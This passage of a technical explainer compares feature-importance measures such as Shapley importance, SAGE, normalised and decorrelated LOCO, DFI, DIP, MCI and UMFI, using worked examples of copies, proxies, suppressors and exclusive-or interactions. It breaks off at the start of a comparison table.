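These are the same scores as for the two independent coin tosses, where each feature supplies a separate bit. Here, though, neither feature has any information of its own. One bit is available from either feature, and the other only from both together. Since every subset of features has the same predictive power in the two systems, no measure calculated from predictive power alone, including Shapley importance, can distinguish them. Williams and Beer's decomposition cannot distinguish them either, because it also assigns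 1 redundant and 1 complementary bit to the coin tosses. The definition by Bertschinger and colleagues can, because it gives each coin toss 1 unique bit.

König and colleagues give an example under squared error:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6 × X₁X₂

The features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each explains 5.25 units of variance alone, and together they explain 10.5, so the gap is 0. Every subset of features explains the same share of the variance of Y as it would if the features were independent and Y were X₁ + X₂.

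Removing the product term and the correlation one at a time shows how large the hidden effects are. Without the product term, the correlation would make the features redundant, with a gap of −1.5. Without the correlation, the product term would make them complementary, with a gap of +6. The two gaps don't add up to 0 because the correlation also lets each feature on its own predict part of the product. When X₁ is far from 0 in either direction, X₂ tends to have the same sign, so the product tends to be large and positive.

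The gap is exactly 0 only when the coefficient is √6 (about 2.45), but it stays small over a wide range. With a coefficient of 2 the gap is −0.5, or about 6% of the joint power, and with a coefficient of 3 it is 0.75, or about 5%. An analyst who found such a small gap in real data might reasonably but wrongly treat the features as separate contributors.

Knowing that the features are mutually independent, as in a designed experiment, can resolve some of this ambiguity. Under squared error, nothing can then offset a joint effect, so the gap equals the total variance of the joint effects that involve the feature. A gap of 0 means that the feature takes part in no joint effects.

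## Does averaging over all subsets of features remove both biases?

A feature's inclusion score is the gain in predictive power when it joins first, and its removal score is the gain when it joins last. Shapley importance averages the gain over every order in which the features could join, so it also counts the positions in between. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player be paid the average amount they add to the group's earnings when players join in random order. For feature importance, the players are the features and the earnings are predictive power.

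With d features there are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and

Shapley importance of X_j = (1/d!) × the sum, over all orders, of v(X_j and the features before it) − v(the features before it)

Many orders place the same set of features before X_j. Grouping them gives an equivalent formula with one term for each set S that lacks X_j:

Shapley importance of X_j = (1/d) × the sum, over all such sets S, of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

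Here C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| of the other d − 1 features. In a random order, X_j is equally likely to be in any of the d positions, and given its position, every subset of the right size is equally likely to precede it. The formula therefore averages the gain over all subsets of each size and then averages over the sizes.

With two features, X_j enters the model either first or last, so its Shapley importance is the mean of its inclusion and removal scores. Each of the two identical blood tests gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and each staircase switch gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 bits. In both cases the scores add up to the features' joint power, because with two features the total from one family of methods exceeds the joint power by as much as the total from the other falls short.

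The first and last positions each have a weight of 1/d, so they matter less as the number of features d grows. With 20 features, they make up a tenth of the average. A feature that both families miss can get credit from the other positions. Suppose the data contain the first switch X₁, the second switch X₂ and an exact copy X₃ of the first. X₁ then has inclusion and removal scores of 0, but it adds the whole bit in the order X₂, X₁, X₃. This is one of six possible orders, so the Shapley importance of X₁ is 1/6. X₃ also gets 1/6, and X₂ gets 4/6.

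### The axioms and their origins in regression

Shapley proved that his average is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. In terms of features, Covert and colleagues give five:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the predictive power of all the features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
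- Monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one prediction problem as in another, its score is at least as high there.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several measures of predictive power, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores under those measures.

Removal and inclusion scores satisfy all of these axioms except efficiency, so the only axiom an analyst gains by switching to Shapley importance is the one that makes scores add up to the total. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that this property is worth having, since they see no reason for importance to be additive when features interact. For example, nothing about the staircase lamp implies that each switch supplies half a bit. An analyst needs shares that add up when dividing a fixed sum among the providers of several data sources, but not when deciding which test to drop.

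Linearity is also controversial. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that dropping it allows other rules, such as one that gives 0 to every feature that adds nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. In the example Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, this rule gives each feature 2.5, although X₁ contributes 4 and X₂ contributes 1 whichever is added first. So linearity is needed for a sensible answer even in a simple case, but Kumar and colleagues object that adding two games together has little meaning. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

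This objection is weaker for global importance, because expected loss is an average over cases. If 60% of a hospital's patients are women, linearity means that a feature's overall score is 0.6 times its score among women plus 0.4 times its score among men, provided the model and its treatment of missing features stay the same.

Statisticians arrived at the same average without game theory. In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding regressors to a linear model one at a time, recording how much each raises the explained variance, and averaging over all orders. The method, now called LMG after their initials, gives the Shapley importance of each regressor when R² is the measure of predictive power. Kruskal drew wider attention to averaging over orders in 1987. Lipovetsky and Conklin made the link to game theory in 2001 with a version known as Shapley net effects. Covert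 and colleagues regard it as similar to SAGE but often impractical, because it requires fitting a separate linear model for every combination of features.

### A product with a proxy

In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's product example, Y = ZW + noise, and a proxy Q has correlation r with Z. The example combines overlap between Z and Q with a joint effect of Z and W. All three features have inclusion scores of 0, while the removal scores are 1 − r² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q.

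The Shapley scores depend on the predictive power of every set of features. A set has no predictive power unless it contains W and either Z or Q. With W and Z the power is 1, whether or not Q is present. With only W and Q, the best prediction is rQW, which has power r². The gains in the six orders of adding the features are as follows.

| Order of joining | Gain from Z | Gain from W | Gain from Q |
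|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 1 − r² | 0 | r² |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 1 − r² | r² | 0 |
| Average | (3 − 2r²)/6 | (3 + r²)/6 | r²/6 |

At r = 0.99, Z has a Shapley importance of 0.17, compared with an inclusion score of 0 and a removal score of 0.02, so an analyst would no longer mistake Z for a useless feature.

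However, the proxy also changes the ranking. The target depends on Z and W in the same way, and without a proxy each scores 0.5. At r = 0.9, Z scores 0.230, W scores 0.635 and Q scores 0.135. Half the credit that Z loses goes to Q, which can replace it. The other half goes to W, because W is now useful when it joins after Q but before Z. W ends up with almost three times the score of Z, only because the data contain a substitute for Z but not for W.

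### How SAGE estimates the average

Calculating Shapley importance exactly requires the predictive power of every subset of features. SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced, avoids this by sampling. It keeps one fitted model and estimates each feature's importance from v_f, the model's predictive power when given each subset. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Calculate the model's average prediction over the data.
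2. Choose a case at random and put the features in a random order. Record the loss of the average prediction for this case.
3. Reveal the value of the first feature in the order. Fill in the missing features with m sampled sets of values, average the model's m predictions, and calculate the loss of that average.
4. Credit the feature with the fall in loss since the previous step. The credit is negative if the loss rose.
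5. Reveal the next feature and repeat steps 3 and 4 until every feature is known.
6. Return to step 2 with a new case and a new order. After n rounds, each feature's score is its average credit.

Suppose the model from the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + x₂, is applied to a case with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 3.5. The average prediction is 0, so the starting loss is 3.5² = 12.25. Revealing X₁ first moves the prediction to 2 and lowers the loss to 2.25, so X₁'s contribution is 10. Revealing X₂ next moves the prediction to 3 and lowers the loss to 0.25, so X₂'s contribution is 2. In the opposite order, each feature's contribution is 6. An estimate from one case and one order is therefore very noisy, but the averages over many cases and orders approach the true values of 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂.

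Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, so halving the standard error takes four times as many rounds. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Calculating a local explanation of the loss for every case and averaging the results can give the same scores, but they found that this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

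### What the sampling shortcut changes

The convergence proof assumes that step 3 draws the missing values from their conditional distribution given the features already revealed. This distribution is hard to estimate, so in practice Covert and colleagues sample from the marginal distribution, drawing the missing values from other rows of the data regardless of the revealed values. Like shuffling, this can create combinations of values that never occur.

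It also changes the estimand. The scores still add up to the model's total predictive power, because the predictions with no features and with all features stay the same. But exact copies can now receive different scores, and a feature the model ignores always gets 0. The scores also lose their link with information about the target, because averaging an optimal model's predictions this way no longer gives the best prediction from the revealed features.

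The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model that is the best predictor of the target. Under squared error, marginal sampling gives X_j the score

b_j × Cov(X_j, Y)

where b_j is the feature's coefficient. To see why, let all the features have mean 0. The prediction from a set S is then the sum of b_kX_k over the features in S. The power of S is twice the covariance of this sum with Y, minus the variance of the sum. The first part is additive, and averaging over orders splits each covariance in the second part equally between the two features involved. The score is therefore 2b_jCov(X_j, Y) − b_jCov(X_j, f), and for the best predictor the two covariances are equal.

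The table compares the two kinds of sampling, with the scores listed in the order of the features in the first column.

| Example | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical blood tests, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.7, 0.3 |
| X₁ and X₂ in Y = X₂ − 0.7X₁, correlation 0.7 | 0.125, 0.385 | 0, 0.51 |
| Z, W and Q in the product example, r = 0.9 | 0.230, 0.635, 0.135 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

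In the product example, marginal sampling gives equal scores to the two features in the formula and nothing to the proxy, which is what many analysts would want. These scores come from the definition rather than the linear formula because the model is f = zw. With the blood tests, the scores depend on how training happened to divide the weight. The suppressor X₁ gets 0, although adding it nearly doubles the explained variance. A useful feature can even get a negative score. For example, if two features have coefficients of 1 and −0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the second scores −0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.2. Marginal sampling can therefore bring back the failure that averaging over subsets was meant to prevent.

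Covert and colleagues consider the shortcut undesirable and encourage work that would make it unnecessary. They note that an attribute such as race may score 0 even if the model depends on postcodes correlated with it. That score accurately describes the model's inputs but could mislead someone auditing the model for discrimination. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditional sampling avoids impossible rows but requires an additional model of how the features depend on one another. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use the conditional version in their simulations, where they know the true distribution of the features.

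### Copies divide the credit

Even with perfect estimation, Shapley importance depends on correlation. For two features with coefficients of 1 and correlation r, each feature's Shapley importance is the mean of its inclusion score, (1 + r)², and its removal score, 1 − r², which equals 1 + r. As r increases from 0 to 0.9, Shapley importance rises from 1 to 1.9 while the removal score falls from 1 to 0.19. Verdinelli and Wasserman found the two measures moving in opposite directions in two of their four simulated examples.

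When the features are exact copies, the average divides their predictive power equally among them. If Y = bX₁ + noise, where X₁ has variance 1 and the data contain d copies of it, each copy has a Shapley importance of b²/d. With ten copies of the blood test, for example, each would score 0.3 instead of 3. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this is misleading, because the scores approach 0 as d grows and an analyst might conclude that none of the features matters.

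Others see the same result as a strength. Williamson and Feng (2020), quoted by Verdinelli and Wasserman, write that Shapley importance clearly addresses correlation because it gives collinear features equal positive scores, where earlier measures gave them 0. The two sides agree about the numbers. Each score is by definition a share of joint credit, and ten scores of 0.3 add up to the correct total of 3. But an analyst who discards every feature scoring below 0.5 would discard all ten tests, just as with removal scores.

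Copies also change the scores of other features. Kumar and colleagues consider two features, A and B, and then add C, an exact copy of B. Before C is added, the Shapley importance of A is the mean of its inclusion and removal scores. Afterwards, it is one third of the inclusion score plus two thirds of the removal score, because A comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. The same reasoning applies to any number of copies. With k copies of B, including the original, A comes before all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), so

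Shapley importance of A = [1/(k + 1)] × inclusion score + [k/(k + 1)] × removal score

Suppose A and B have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so A's inclusion score is 2.25 and its removal score is 0.75. A's Shapley importance is 1.5 with one copy of B, 1.25 with two and 1.05 with four. As the number of copies grows, it approaches the removal score, which understates the information A shares with B. If A and B are instead the two staircase switches, adding copies of B raises A's Shapley importance from 0.5 towards 1.

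These changes occur although the extra columns contain no new information. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature that is perfectly correlated with an apparently harmless one. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model would then produce different numbers if only one of them treated the harmless feature as separate. Treating the copies as one group solves the problem, since Shapley importance can divide credit among groups as easily as among single features. But the analyst must again decide which features belong together, which is much harder when they overlap only partly.

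### Is credit for a proxy a mistake?

Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that Shapley importance can give credit to a feature with no role in the true relationship. In their example, Y = γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise, and all d features, including X₁, are identical with variance 1. Removal gives X₁ a score of 0, but its Shapley importance is positive. Their 2023 preprint gives the value as γ²d², which exceeds the features' joint power of γ²(d − 1)². The efficiency and symmetry axioms require the d copies to share that joint power equally, so the correct value is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With γ = 1 and d = 10, X₁ scores 8.1 out of a total of 81.

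The correction does not affect their argument, but exact copies are a poor test of it. When X₁ and X₂ are always equal, replacing X₂ with X₁ in the formula fits the data just as well, so nothing in the data shows that X₁ has no role. An imperfect proxy is a better test. In the earlier example with Y = X₂ + 0.5X₃ + noise, where X₁ is a proxy for X₂ with correlation 0.9, X₁ scores 0.81 by inclusion and 0 by removal. Its Shapley importance is the average, 0.405, while the independent feature X₃ gets 0.25. Shapley importance therefore ranks the proxy above a feature that enters the true relationship, as inclusion does.

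Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply that assigning shared credit to a proxy "is not an error". Shapley importance measures average usefulness across all sets of features, and a proxy is useful in every set that lacks the feature it stands in for. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead require a measure to be 0 exactly when the best prediction from all the features does not depend on the feature in question. Shapley importance cannot both meet this requirement and reflect how well a proxy predicts by itself.

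The reply is a convincing defence of the estimand, but it doesn't make the score suitable for every decision. If a hospital always has X₂ and wants to know what else to measure, the Shapley ranking puts the proxy, which would add nothing, above X₃. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among researchers who study discrimination. Some want to credit proxies because a lender can discriminate through neighbourhood without using race, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that doesn't affect the model's output.

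### Averaging over poor models

Most subsets of a large feature set make poor predictive models, and Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why a feature's contribution to them should matter. The ten noisy measurements of one signal show that such models can strongly influence the score. Each measurement adds 0.5 when it comes first, 0.17 when second and only 0.009 when last. Its Shapley importance is the average over the ten positions, 0.091. The first position contributes 0.5/10 = 0.05, so more than half of the score comes from comparing one measurement with none. That comparison is of little use to an analyst who will always have at least eight measurements.

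A related complaint is that Shapley values are hard to interpret. A removal score of 7.2 means that dropping the feature raises expected loss by 7.2, but Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It is the expected fall in loss when the feature is added, if all the features are added in a random order. Few analysts add features that way, so the number seldom corresponds to a choice they face.

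Shapley importance also takes a lot of computation. Sampling reduces the number of subsets, but Verdinelli and Wasserman cite Williamson and Feng's finding that the number sampled must grow in proportion to the number of rows for accurate inference. If a model is refitted for each subset, this can mean training thousands of models. SAGE does not refit, but its usual shortcut changes what it estimates. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley importance is unsuitable for general use, though it may help in special cases such as computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs.

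### What the average repairs

In the population, averaging over all subsets removes the most serious failure of both families, which is giving a score of 0 to a feature with usable information. Under v, adding a feature never reduces predictive power, so there are no negative gains to cancel the positive ones, and the average is 0 only if the feature adds nothing to any subset. An informative feature therefore scores above 0 even if it is useful only in combination with other features and has an exact copy.

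This guarantee does not extend to marginal sampling, as the suppressor example shows. A positive score can also be very small. Morzywołek and colleagues list two situations in which Shapley importance is close to 0: when a feature is highly correlated with many others, and when it is predictive only in combination with all the others. Ten exact copies of a fair-bit target score 0.1 bits each. Each switch of the ten-switch lamp also scores 0.1 bits, although its removal score is a whole bit. In a small sample, an analyst might not be able to tell scores of this size from noise.

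The average also combines overlap and joint effects in one number. The following examples each have a joint power of 1 under squared error.

| Relationship | Inclusion score of each feature | Removal score of each feature | Shapley importance of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y equals X₁, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y = X₁ + X₂, independent, each with variance 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
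| Y = X₁X₂, independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley importance is the same in all three cases, although dropping one feature removes none of the predictive power in the first, half of it in the second and all of it in the third.

Additive importance measures lose some information because they approximate v for each set by summing its features' scores. Inclusion scores reproduce v for the smallest sets, while removal scores reproduce it for the largest. Covert and colleagues point out that Shapley scores give the best additive approximation to v over all subsets, as measured by a particular weighted sum of squared errors. This approximation is exact for the empty and full sets but generally inexact for those in between. The smallest and largest of these get the most weight. With ten features, each set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as each set of five.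 Two scores of 0.5 therefore imply that either feature alone has a power of 0.5, when the true value is 1 for the copies and 0 for the product.

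## Can overlap and joint effects be measured separately?

Shapley importance mixes overlap and joint effects. Researchers have tried to avoid this by correcting the removal score for correlation, transforming the features until they no longer overlap, splitting each score into parts, or replacing the Shapley average with a maximum.

Two small cases help compare these methods. In both, the features have a joint power of 1 under squared error. In the copies case, X₁ has variance 1, and X₂ and Y both equal X₁. In the exclusive-or case, X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁X₂. This is the staircase lamp example with the switch positions labeled −1 and 1.

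### Dividing LOCO by the unexplained variance

In a linear model, the removal score of X_j is its squared coefficient times the variance in X_j that the other features leave unexplained. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose dividing by that variance:

Normalised LOCO of X_j = removal score of X_j / E[(X_j − E[X_j | all other features])²]

For two features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the removal score and the unexplained variance are both 0.02. Dividing the first by the second gives each feature a score of 1, as it would without the correlation. A proxy with a coefficient of 0 still scores 0. The correction also works for the product ZW with a proxy Q for Z. Z's removal score and unexplained variance are both 1 − r², so Z scores 1. W also scores 1, and Q scores 0.

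Normalised LOCO, unlike the removal score, does not measure lost accuracy. At a correlation of 0.99, dropping a feature with a normalised score of 1 raises the loss by only 0.02. Normalised LOCO also depends on the feature's units. Recording a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms leaves the removal score unchanged but divides normalised LOCO by a million, so an analyst should standardise the features before ranking them.

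Outside linear models, correlation can still change the normalised LOCO. Suppose Y = X₁², and X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation r. The normalised LOCO of X₁ is then 2 + 2r², which rises from 2 to almost 4 as r increases from 0 towards 1, although the relationship between X₁ and Y stays the same. If X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, the normalised LOCO is 0/0, which is undefined.

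### Asking what LOCO would be without the correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman's other correction, decorrelated LOCO, imagines a population in which X_j is independent of the other features R. Each keeps its own distribution, and Y depends on the features exactly as before. Let μ be the best prediction from all the features, and let μ₀(R) be the average of μ over the whole distribution of X_j with R held fixed. Then

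Decorrelated LOCO of X_j = E[(μ(X_j, R) − μ₀(R))²] / Var(X_j)

where the expectation treats X_j and R as independent. In a linear model this again gives the squared coefficient. For Y = X₁² it gives 2 at every correlation below 1, so it succeeds where normalised LOCO fails.

Verdinelli and Wasserman nevertheless call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain", because it introduces two other kinds of bias. The more obvious one comes from regions with little data. To estimate decorrelated LOCO, an analyst combines the value of X_j from one row with the other features from another, which produces the same impossible combinations as shuffling. In their simulation with W, Z = 3W² + δ and the target 5W plus noise, the estimator needs predictions for cases like W = 0 and Z = 12, but Z is near 0 in every real case with W = 0. With 1,000 rows, the estimate was far too low. Normalised LOCO avoids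 this problem because it uses only combinations that occur. In the other three simulations, decorrelated LOCO was the measure least affected by correlation.

The other bias comes from errors in the fitted model. If the model's typical error is 0.1, the resulting bias is on the order of 0.1², or 0.01, in LOCO and 0.1 in decorrelated LOCO. As the sample grows, a flexible model's error usually shrinks more slowly than the confidence interval, so a large sample can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating how common each combination of features is. That estimate is poor when features are strongly correlated, which is when decorrelated LOCO would be most useful.

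When two features are exact copies, the data cannot determine decorrelated LOCO. The models x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 make identical predictions for every real case, but X₁ scores 1 under the first and 0.25 under the second. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is right to say that the importance can't be estimated here, though they call this a matter of opinion. They recommend normalised LOCO for general use.

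They also sketch a compromise that keeps the Shapley average but changes its weights. The new weights favour sets of features that predict well and depend little on the feature of interest. In the product example, the ideal set for scoring Z is W alone, because W is independent of Z and the two together predict as well as all three features. Adding Z to W gains 1, which is the decorrelated LOCO of Z. In two examples, the compromise came closer to decorrelated LOCO than the ordinary removal score did, but they offer it only as a proof of concept.

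### Transforming the features until they are independent

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) applies the removal score to features that no longer overlap. The method, DFI, has three steps.

1. Transform the original features into the same number of independent "latent" features. By default, the latent features have standard normal distributions, and the method looks for the transformation that moves the data points as little as possible on average.
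2. Calculate the removal score of each latent feature. Since the latent features are independent, none can substitute for another.
3. Pass the scores back. Each original feature receives a share of each latent score, weighted by the square of how strongly the original feature responds when that latent feature changes.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let Y = X₁ plus noise, so X₂ is a proxy. The transformation gives independent latent features L₁ and L₂ with

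X₁ = 0.894L₁ + 0.447L₂

X₂ = 0.447L₁ + 0.894L₂

Since Y depends on X₁ alone, L₁ has a removal score of 0.894² = 0.8 and L₂ a score of 0.447² = 0.2. X₁ then receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and X₂ receives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. These scores add up to the joint power of 1. Du and colleagues show that in linear models with normal features of variance 1 the scores always add up to the joint power, and that the method reproduces a way of dividing R² that Genizi published in 1993.

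Shapley importance gives the same scores, 0.68 and 0.32. With two standardised normal features and a linear target, the two methods agree for any coefficients and any correlation, so the objection that a proxy gets credit also applies to DFI in this case. The methods differ when features interact. If the correlation between Z and its proxy Q is 0.8 in the product example, DFI gives Z 0.68, Q 0.32 and W 1, while Shapley importance gives them 0.29, 0.11 and 0.61. Under DFI, unlike Shapley importance, adding a proxy for Z does not change the score of W.

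But the DFI scores in this example add up to 2, while the joint power is 1. Du and colleagues prove that the latent scores count each joint effect once for every latent feature involved, as removal scores do for independent features. DFI therefore deals with overlap but does not report joint effects separately.

The result also depends on the transformation. For two exact copies of a feature, the default transformation gives each copy half of the joint power. But Du and colleagues give an example in which one latent feature equals the shared value and the other is pure noise, and each copy then receives the full joint power. They accept that DFI is a family of measures, and advise analysts to report their settings and test how sensitive the results are to them.

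One of these settings, ε, controls how much the transformation blurs the correspondence between original and latent features. This blurring ensures that a unique solution exists even for discrete features. The choice of ε has a large effect on features with only two values. With little blurring, a switch position jumps from −1 to 1 as its latent feature crosses 0, and the third step squares this extremely steep slope. In the exclusive-or case, the latent scores are each close to 1, but at ε = 0.001, a value that Du and colleagues use, each switch's final score is about 1,000. DFI is therefore better suited to continuous features.

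DFI can also assign importance to a feature that has no predictive use. When Du and colleagues repeated the simulation with W and Z = 3W² + δ, DFI assigned part of the importance to Z. They suggest that Z may be valuable because it carries information about the size of W, but under squared error, knowing the size without the sign does not help. They describe this as a case that their method misspecifies.

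Du and colleagues intend DFI to show which measurements carry a signal, including those that duplicate one another. They do not recommend it for choosing which features to keep.

### Splitting the gap into interaction and dependence

König and colleagues keep the inclusion and removal scores and explain the difference between them. They call their decomposition DIP, for "disentangling interactions and dependencies". It begins with the best prediction that adds one function of X_j to one function of the other features R:

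g(X) = g_j(X_j) + g_R(R)

Both functions can be as flexible as necessary, and g_R may include interactions among the features in R. Whatever the best unrestricted prediction contains beyond g is the pure interaction, h. Neither X_j alone nor R alone can predict any part of h. König and colleagues prove that, under squared error,

Removal score − inclusion score = Var(h) − cross-predictability − 2Cov(g_j, g_R)

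The first term is the predictive power that requires an interaction between X_j and R. Cross-predictability is the variance of g_j that R can predict plus the variance of g_R that X_j can predict. The last term is negative when the two effects tend to move the prediction in the same direction and positive when they tend to offset each other.

König and colleagues illustrate this with students' exam points. X₁ records whether a student did the homework and X₂ whether the student studied for at least ten hours. Each is 1 for half of the students, and the two agree for 75% of them. If each activity adds 4 points, the features are redundant. If doing either or both adds 8 points in total, the inclusion scores stay the same but an interaction raises the removal scores. In a third version, X₂ records attendance at a review session, which is worth 2 points but mostly attracts students who skipped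 the homework, so the two agree for 25%. The table gives the parts for X₁ in each version, then for the earlier example in which the two scores were equal despite a correlation of 0.5.

| Target | Inclusion score | Interaction | Cross-predictability | Covariance | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4X₁ + 4X₂, positive correlation | 9 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 3 |
| 8 × (X₁ or X₂), positive correlation | 9 | +3 | −2 | −4 | 6 |
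| 4X₁ + 2X₂, negative correlation | 2.25 | 0 | −1.25 | +2 | 3 |
| X₁ + X₂ + √6 × X₁X₂, correlation 0.5 | 5.25 | +2.7 | −0.74 | −1.96 | 5.25 |

In the last row, the interaction cancels the two dependence terms exactly. Predictive power is therefore the same for every set of features as it would be with independent features and additive effects. The decomposition still distinguishes the two cases, because all three terms would be 0 in the independent, additive case. The interaction is smaller than the variance of the product term because an additive function of correlated features can partly approximate their product. With a correlation of 0.5, the best additive approximation to X₁X₂ is 0.4(X₁² + X₂²) plus a constant, and only the remainder counts as an interaction.

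The decomposition can also separate overlap from joint effects in the case where Williams and Beer's measure failed. In a numerical version, A, B and C are independent and each is −1 or 1, X₁ contains A and B, X₂ contains A and C, and Y = A + BC. Each feature alone explains 1 unit of variance and the pair explains 2, the same as when the features are two independent coin tosses and Y is their sum. But here the best additive prediction is A, so the interaction BC accounts for 1 unit, which offsets a dependence term of −1.

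The review session in the third row is a suppressor, and König and colleagues found a similar pattern for residual sugar in data on 6,496 wines. Sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores but little predictive power alone. It increases a wine's density, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each partly hides the other's effect until a model includes both. Citric acidity was one of the best single predictors, but its LOCO score was near zero because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity.

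DIP requires three model fits for each feature, in addition to the full model. It applies only to squared error, and its accuracy depends on how well the fitted models approximate the best possible ones. For example, if the full model fails to learn an interaction, the interaction term will be too small.

It also treats the other features as a single block, so it misses an exclusive-or switch that has a copy in the data. The other features then predict Y perfectly, so the additive prediction can use g_R alone, and the switch's inclusion score, interaction and net dependence are all 0. Comparing the two different switches without the copy would give an interaction of 1.

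### Taking the largest gain

Catav, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, replace the Shapley average with a maximum:

Marginal contribution importance of X_j = the largest value of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S of other features

This measure, MCI, gives each copy a score of 1, because a copy adds 1 to the empty set. Each exclusive-or switch also scores 1, because it adds 1 when the other switch is known. A copied switch still scores 1, because its largest gain still comes from joining the other switch. MCI therefore detects the copied switch, which both families and the block version of DIP miss.

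Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three axioms. A feature's importance must be at least its removal score, dropping other features must never increase that importance, and the measure must be the smallest that satisfies these two conditions. Catav and colleagues intend MCI for scientists who use a model to learn about a phenomenon such as a disease. If several genes carry the same information about the disease, these scientists would want all the genes to score highly, even if a model needs only one.

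Catav and colleagues give an example with three independent fair bits, where Y is 1 if the first bit is 1 and at least one of the others is also 1. Shapley importance gives the bits 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three copies of the first bit are added, each of the four identical bits scores 0.15 and the other two bits score 0.18 each, so the most informative bit ranks last. MCI gives the original bits 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 with or without the copies. In breast cancer data, Catav and colleagues added three copies of the top-ranked gene, BCL11A. Its Shapley importance fell and the third-ranked gene moved to first, while the top of the MCI ranking did not change.

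MCI scores need not add up to the joint power of the features. For the ten noisy measurements of one signal, they equal the inclusion scores, so their sum is far larger than the joint power. A score of 1 also doesn't show whether a feature is informative alone or only in combination. Catav and colleagues point out that the set S that gives the largest gain provides context for the score. Reporting this set with the score would distinguish the two cases, because the set is empty for a copy and contains the other switch for an exclusive-or switch.

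Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, because with 20 features each one has 524,288 possible gains. Sampling only some of the sets reduces the computation, but it can miss the best set and give a score that is too low. Errors in the estimated gains tend to make the score too high, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. This is a likely reason why MCI can give positive scores to features unrelated to the target. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022) identifies these positive scores as one of three weaknesses of MCI, along with the amount of computation it needs and its tendency to underestimate correlated features that interact.

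Correlation causes that underestimate because features that interact can also partly substitute for each other. Suppose Y = X₁X₂, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Together they explain 1.25 units of variance, and each explains 0.5 alone. Adding X₁ raises the explained variance by 0.5 without X₂ and by 0.75 with X₂. The first gain leaves out the interaction, and the second leaves out the 0.5 that X₂ already explains. The MCI of X₁ is the larger gain, 0.75.

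Ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) removes the overlap first. It transforms the features into a set S that is independent of X_j, then measures how much predictive power X_j adds to S. In the example, S is X₂ − 0.5X₁, the part of X₂ that X₁ does not predict. S alone does not help predict the average of Y, so adding X₁ gains the full 1.25. UMFI also avoids the search over subsets, because each feature needs only one transformation and two measurements of predictive power.

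S must be a function of the original features, be independent of X_j, and, together with X_j, contain as much information about Y as all the original features. Janssen and colleagues prove that linear regression meets these conditions when the features and the target are jointly normal. Under further causal assumptions, they show that UMFI is positive only if the feature causes the target, the target causes the feature, or both have a common cause. A suppressor such as the weight of a patient's clothes scores 0 by this rule, although it improves predictions.

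Jointly normal data contain no interactions, so the proof doesn't cover the cases in which inclusion scores fail. Linear regression can also fail to remove overlap when a relationship is curved. For example, if Z = 3W² + δ and the target is Z plus noise, W and Z are uncorrelated, so regression leaves Z unchanged. UMFI then gives W a score of 0, although W alone explains 18 of the 19 units of variance the features can explain. Janssen and colleagues also use optimal transport, which can remove more general kinds of dependence.

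The three conditions do not always determine a unique score either. In the exclusive-or case, both S = X₂ and S = X₁X₂ satisfy them. X₂ is the obvious choice because it is already independent of X₁, and it gives X₁ a score of 1. With S = X₁X₂, X₁ scores 0 because the product is Y itself and X₁ adds nothing to it. A procedure that changes the features as little as possible would choose X₂, but the definition does not require minimal change.

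### Exact copies and exclusive-or compared

Of these methods, only DIP gives separate numbers for overlap and joint effects. MCI and UMFI find the important features in both cases but give them the same scores. The table shows each method's results for X₁ and X₂.

| Method | Exact copies | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
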